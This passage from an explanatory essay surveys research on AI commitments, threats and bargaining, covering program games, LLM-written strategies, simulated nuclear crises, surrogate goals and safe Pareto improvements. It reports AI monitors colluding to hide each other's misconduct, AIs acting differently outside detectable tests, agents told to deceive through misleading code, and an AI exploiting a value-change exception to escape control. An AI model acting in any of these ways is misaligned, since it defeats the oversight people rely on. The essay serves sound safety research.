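The paper treats cooperation between the programs as a model of collusion, so more cooperation isn't necessarily good. For example, developers may use one AI to check another's work. If the two know enough about each other, both may keep quiet about misconduct that each would otherwise report. Transparency then benefits both AIs but harms the people relying on them.

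Duclaux and colleagues also proved a result for any two-player game. If each player could switch to any other behaviour without changing what its opponent observes, the information makes no difference to which outcomes the players can sustain without randomising. Even detailed information about an AI is therefore useless if none of it depends on what the AI will actually do. Black-box tests have this problem when an AI can tell a test from the real situation, because it can change its behaviour outside the tests without affecting their results.

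The experiments did not test extortion. They covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program had to output either "cooperate" or "defect", so none could enforce the lopsided 60% deal that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Threats might have a similar threshold, since a target also needs to know enough about a threatener to believe the threat. Testing this would require a separate experiment, using a game where one side can make demands.

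### Language models that write programs for each other

Most work on program games uses programs that researchers wrote by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models could understand such code. Each model saw one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that use randomness.

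In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs could read each other's code while playing ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw the opposing code and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. The other game was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the other player collects a coin of that colour.

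The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception, including misleading code, wherever it helped. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged the agents' strategies. The agents told to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Agents of all three kinds generally scored highest against the cooperative ones, which the deceptive agents and the plain score-maximisers both exploited moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to model a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, but so was an all-deceptive one, so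 deception could persist once it was common.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to transparency. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first of the ten stages, and after that they relied more on the history of play, as players do in any repeated game. The commitments were also short-lived, since each agent could replace its program after ten rounds. Programs could retaliate against defection, but neither game had a separate move for making a demand and backing it with a costly punishment.

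### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, let language models threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn.

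The models made 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2, which often failed to follow through, made 241 of the threats, so the average mostly reflects its results. Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently, but opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate, 29%. These rates don't show how much difference the threats made, since opponents might have de-escalated anyway.

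The rules may also have made threats less effective. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and in several scenarios the models were warned that backing down would be disastrous. Threats of strategic nuclear attack counted for much less in the territorial scoring until one side had used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, so models de-escalated only by making less aggressive moves.

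Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. This finding rests on a very small comparison, one game in which each model played against a copy of itself.

| Pairing | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

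The claim fits the Claude game but not the other two. The pair with low credibility was the first of the three to make a nuclear move. The two copies of GPT-5.2, a pair with high credibility, played all 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different scenarios, so the difference between them may have nothing to do with credibility.

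The evidence better supports a narrower point, that an agent can invite aggression by being credibly restrained. Opponents often rated GPT-5.2 as highly likely to do what it said, and in games without a deadline its statements and actions were mostly restrained. It lost all four of those games against other models, whose written reasoning shows them exploiting its restraint. In games with a fixed deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won six of eight. In two of those games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack.

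The threats in this test were backed at most by reputation. The models could not bind themselves to a response or inspect each other's code, so the results don't show what would happen if they could. Newer models have also replaced all three.

An automated launch system would be one way to add a binding commitment. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that people may find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans then have less control over the response. This fits Schelling's argument about giving up the option to back down. But the experiments tested people, and an AI facing such a threat might judge it differently, especially if it could inspect the system.

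## Attempts since 2020 to keep helpful commitments and weaken threats

An agent that can bind itself to a threat can usually also bind itself to a more careful commitment. Clifton's agenda proposed using this ability to attach a reasonable offer to each threat, or to redirect threats towards something the target doesn't really value. Later work has mostly developed the second idea, while other researchers have asked whether AIs should be able to commit so strongly at all.

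### Threats with an offer attached

If two agents each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize, both carry out their threats. Clifton suggests "careful commitments", in which each agent commits to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a stated split of the prize. If both name the same split, both accept it and neither carries out its threat.

An agent would prefer this if its share is worth more than it expects from the original game. Clifton estimates that expected value as the average payoff when both sides choose at random, which is −0.1 each in his version of Chicken. By that standard, any division of the prize is better for both agents than the original game.

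Many splits pass the test, so the agents may not pick the same one. If they define a fair split differently, like the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example, each may reject the other's split, and both must then carry out their threats. Slightly different estimates of the payoffs can have the same effect. Clifton proposes committing to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, so that the agents can correct small mismatches. But they would still have to settle on compatible procedures, and a careful commitment does not protect an agent against an opponent that has already committed to demanding everything.

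### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. For example, an AI might adopt the goal of preventing platinum spheres of one exact size from existing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

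Clifton applies it to the threat game. The target acts through a representative that has the surrogate goal, and threatening this goal takes slightly fewer of the threatener's resources than threatening the target's real goals. The table lists the target's real payoff first.

| | Threat against the true goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Representative gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
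| Representative refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

The threatener does at least as well by threatening the surrogate goal, whatever the representative does. In the earlier case, where the threatener makes a threat 60% of the time and the target gives in to half of the threats, moving the threats to the surrogate goal cuts the target's average loss from 4.5 to 1.5 and raises the threatener's average gain from 0.9 to 0.93. The target still gives in as often as before, and its loss falls only because it no longer suffers when it refuses.

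The target loses nothing when its representative refuses a surrogate threat, so it would prefer a representative that always refuses. But a threatener that expected this would go back to threatening the target's true goal. The representative must therefore treat a carried-out surrogate threat as a loss of 10 and give in as often as the target would have.

The threatener also has to believe that it will. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, suggests compensating for any doubt by reducing what the threatener loses when it carries out a surrogate threat. If the target gives in to half of all ordinary threats, the reduction in Clifton's table is large enough only if the threatener expects the representative to give in at least 49.3% of the time. If the loss were 1 instead of 1.9, 41.7% would be enough. But a larger reduction also makes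 threats more profitable. Ordinary threats stop being profitable once targets refuse more than 71% of them, while surrogate threats with the larger reduction stay profitable until the refusal rate exceeds 83%.

Clifton lists several practical obstacles to using surrogate goals. Advanced AIs are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so an AI might have to demonstrate its surrogate goal through its actions, which could interfere with its real aims. A cryptographic proof might reveal the goal without revealing how the AI will respond to a particular threat. An AI might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, and give up more resources as it makes each new goal more attractive to threaten. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes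 it hard to choose a goal that will draw threats without inviting many more.

### Milder conflict with the same demands

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, for players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players may not know how their representatives will play, but they can look for instructions that help everyone however the representatives play. For example, two states could tell their delegates to bargain as usual but, if talks fail, to settle the dispute with a simulated war instead of a real one. This resembles Powell's lottery, and the states don't have to agree on a fair division first.

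In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) build such improvements from renegotiation programs. Each program contains a default program, which it follows if the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate. If both renegotiate, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

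DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example with two agents, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a successor AI. A demands half of the influence over those values, whatever B does. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so by default B triggers the device. With renegotiation programs, both agents make the same demands, but when the demands clash, both propose that each side try to take over without using a doomsday device. They still fight, but both prefer this to the doomsday outcome.

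### Why each side might agree

An agent deciding alone may not want to adopt a change that would help everyone if everyone adopted it, because being open to renegotiation might weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that openness doesn't weaken an agent's position if the agent is certain that nobody will punish it for being open. Without such punishment, an opponent whose program doesn't reach a new deal with the agent's program treats the agent exactly as it would have if the agent had used its default program. Adding renegotiation then either improves the result or changes nothing. The proof also assumes that agents choose to renegotiate when they would otherwise be indifferent. It doesn't require them to predict each other correctly, which matters because wrong predictions are a main cause of clashing demands.

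The agents must also agree on which improvement to use, and this could restart the original dispute. In one of the paper's examples, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each assistant might then propose a different improvement.

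In the paper's partial solution, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Each assistant can safely include the third slot because it gives the other user a payoff of only 1, no more than that user would get by conceding completely, so the other side gains nothing by holding out for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. They also show that these methods can't guarantee more.

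In Clifton's game of Chicken, the guarantee means that neither driver does worse than −1, whereas a crash would give each of them −10. In the threat game, the lowest efficient payoffs are −5 for the target and 0 for the threatener. The guarantee therefore protects the target from losing 10, but the target may still lose 5, as much as it would by giving in to every threat.

DiGiovanni's agenda lists several weaknesses in the proof. An agent that doesn't renegotiate might demand more from any opponent that does, because it responds only to whether the opponent renegotiates, not to the details of the opponent's program. One of the paper's algorithms also offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so an opponent risks little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional should fix this, though DiGiovanni still wants to check this formally. Each agent must also be able to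 verify how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances, which is harder than verifying what it did. A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, adds that an agent might opt out to signal that it is aggressive.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), uses commitments that others can check afterwards, which reduces the need to verify them in advance. For instance, representatives could play a harmless substitute game whose result determines what the players do in the real one. Computing whether a safe improvement of this type exists is easy in some settings and hard in others.

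### Whether milder conflict encourages higher demands

If agents know that a failed negotiation will be less destructive, they may take more risks. In Chicken, suppose an agreement reduces each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 2. Refusing to yield is then worth 1 − 3*q* when the other driver refuses with probability *q*, and yielding is worth −*q*. The two values are equal when *q* is one half, so in the random equilibrium each driver now refuses half the time.

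| | Each driver refuses | Chance of a crash | Each driver's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash costs 10 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| A crash costs 2, and drivers behave as before | 10% | 1% | −0.02 |
| A crash costs 2, and drivers adjust | 50% | 25% | −0.5 |

The milder crash helps both drivers if they behave as before, but once they adjust, both end up worse off than with the deadly crash. A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to keep the agents' demands the same as if conflict were still as harmful.

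DiGiovanni considers two versions of this requirement. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would if the other side had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first requirement, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it expected no safety net. The higher demand makes conflict more likely with anyone who doesn't take part. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter version is necessary, but the Chicken example suggests that something like it is necessary, because the harm there comes from what drivers expect before they meet.

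The stricter version is also hard to satisfy. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years and, until then, makes many decisions differently because they expect the AI to have a surrogate goal. It may help for an AI to adopt the surrogate goal before it sets its demands, because it will then care about the threats those demands might provoke. An AI that sets its demands first can be reckless, knowing that the threats will later target something it doesn't yet value.

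Oesterheld also describes what he calls a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. A surrogate goal may not be an agent's best option even if it improves on the agent's default behaviour. For example, a target that can bind its representative to a surrogate goal could presumably also bind it to refuse all threats, and would lose nothing if the threatener saw this commitment in time.

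One reply is that an agent should adopt the surrogate goal before considering other commitments. DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach avoids the problem more directly, because their improvement doesn't depend on one default. An agent can choose any program, including one that refuses every threat, and then add a clause for renegotiating if that program leads to disaster. This seems to solve most of the problem for renegotiation, provided the assumption about punishment holds. It helps less with surrogate goals, because a target that can reliably deter threats has little use for one.

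### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty decisions by people or earlier AIs could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, and thinks this would add little risk. That seems optimistic, because the exception's safety depends on how well developers can distinguish a surrogate goal from other changes of values, and an AI that wanted to escape human control would have a reason to exploit the exception.

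The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. It would look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, or fail to gather relevant information before a high-stakes decision. Testing would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The Center would also check whether simply giving a model material on the subject improves its behaviour. It plans to share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies, but warns that training models to avoid premature commitments could make them delay helpful ones too.

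This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports a first round of tests and a benchmark in development, and says a staff shortage is holding back progress. DiGiovanni's guide *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out next steps and tries to define which behaviours are unambiguously bad. DiGiovanni acknowledges that even clear failures in today's models may reveal little about later ones.

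### Revealing secrets only to those who commit

Renegotiation limits the damage when demands are incompatible, but private information can prevent a settlement. Clifton cites Fey and Ramsay's result that, when each side's strength is secret, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is destructive enough, because the settlement has to satisfy the strongest opponent each side might face.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state wins 80% of wars against a weak one and 50% against a strong one, so it expects to win 65% of the time. If war costs each side 0.1, a strong state will not accept less than 0.55. No split can give both sides that much, so some wars will happen. If each knew the other's strength, they could always find a split they both preferred to war.

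Revealing private information may be dangerous, because proof of an army's strength might also expose its weak points. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), proposes commitments under which an agent discloses private information to another only if the other has made a suitable commitment in return. For example, a state could reveal its military plans only to a rival that has committed not to exploit them. The paper proves a folk theorem that gives conditions under which such commitments can sustain outcomes that are efficient given everything the agents privately know. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, it shows that good outcomes are possible but doesn't show that agents will reach them.

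### Limiting the power to commit

All of these proposals rely on AIs being able to make strong commitments. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this ability dual-use. An AI could commit to erasing confidential information after using it, which people can't reliably do. But ransomware would work better if hackers could commit to restoring a victim's data after payment. This commitment is a promise, so allowing promises and banning threats would not be enough to prevent extortion.

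Hammond and colleagues' main historical example is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. It made retaliation more credible, but once triggered it left little chance to stop or correct a mistake. They point out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that people can't intervene. This gives states and companies a reason to remove human control even where errors would be catastrophic.

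One proposal is to restrict the domains in which AIs may make commitments and the kinds they may make, and to keep people involved in the most dangerous decisions. Existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command already try to do the latter. But a person's presence doesn't guarantee control. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

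A human override can also weaken good commitments as much as bad ones. In the threat game, extortion fails once the chance of an override exceeds 50%. In Fearon's model, the promise of an even split that would prevent the war fails at a lower chance of an override. Peace is worth 5 to the weaker state if the promise holds but only 0.5 if an override cancels it after the first period. Attacking today is worth 3, so the weaker state attacks once the chance of an override exceeds about 44%.

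Selective limits on commitment would work better, much as courts enforce loans but not blackmail. Hammond and colleagues also suggest algorithms that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change, and identifiers for individual AI agents, so that others can track their reputations. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying out each one and escape punishment afterwards. A reputation for keeping promises is usually easier to maintain, so reputation is a more promising way to favour cooperation than a general limit on commitment. However, it offers little protection against a single threat whose gains outweigh any later punishment.

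Research on these questions carries a similar risk. Clifton worried that it could strengthen threats, and he warned that naive use of idealised models of rationality could do harm, as critics say it did in Cold War strategy. He therefore treated the dangers of the research as a subject to study. As one precaution, the Center plans for now to keep its benchmark for reasoning about safe Pareto improvements internal, partly because training models on it might improve their conceptual reasoning more generally. Work on verifying commitments is harder to limit to helpful uses, because a method that lets an AI prove it will honour a renegotiated deal could also let it prove it will carry out a threat.
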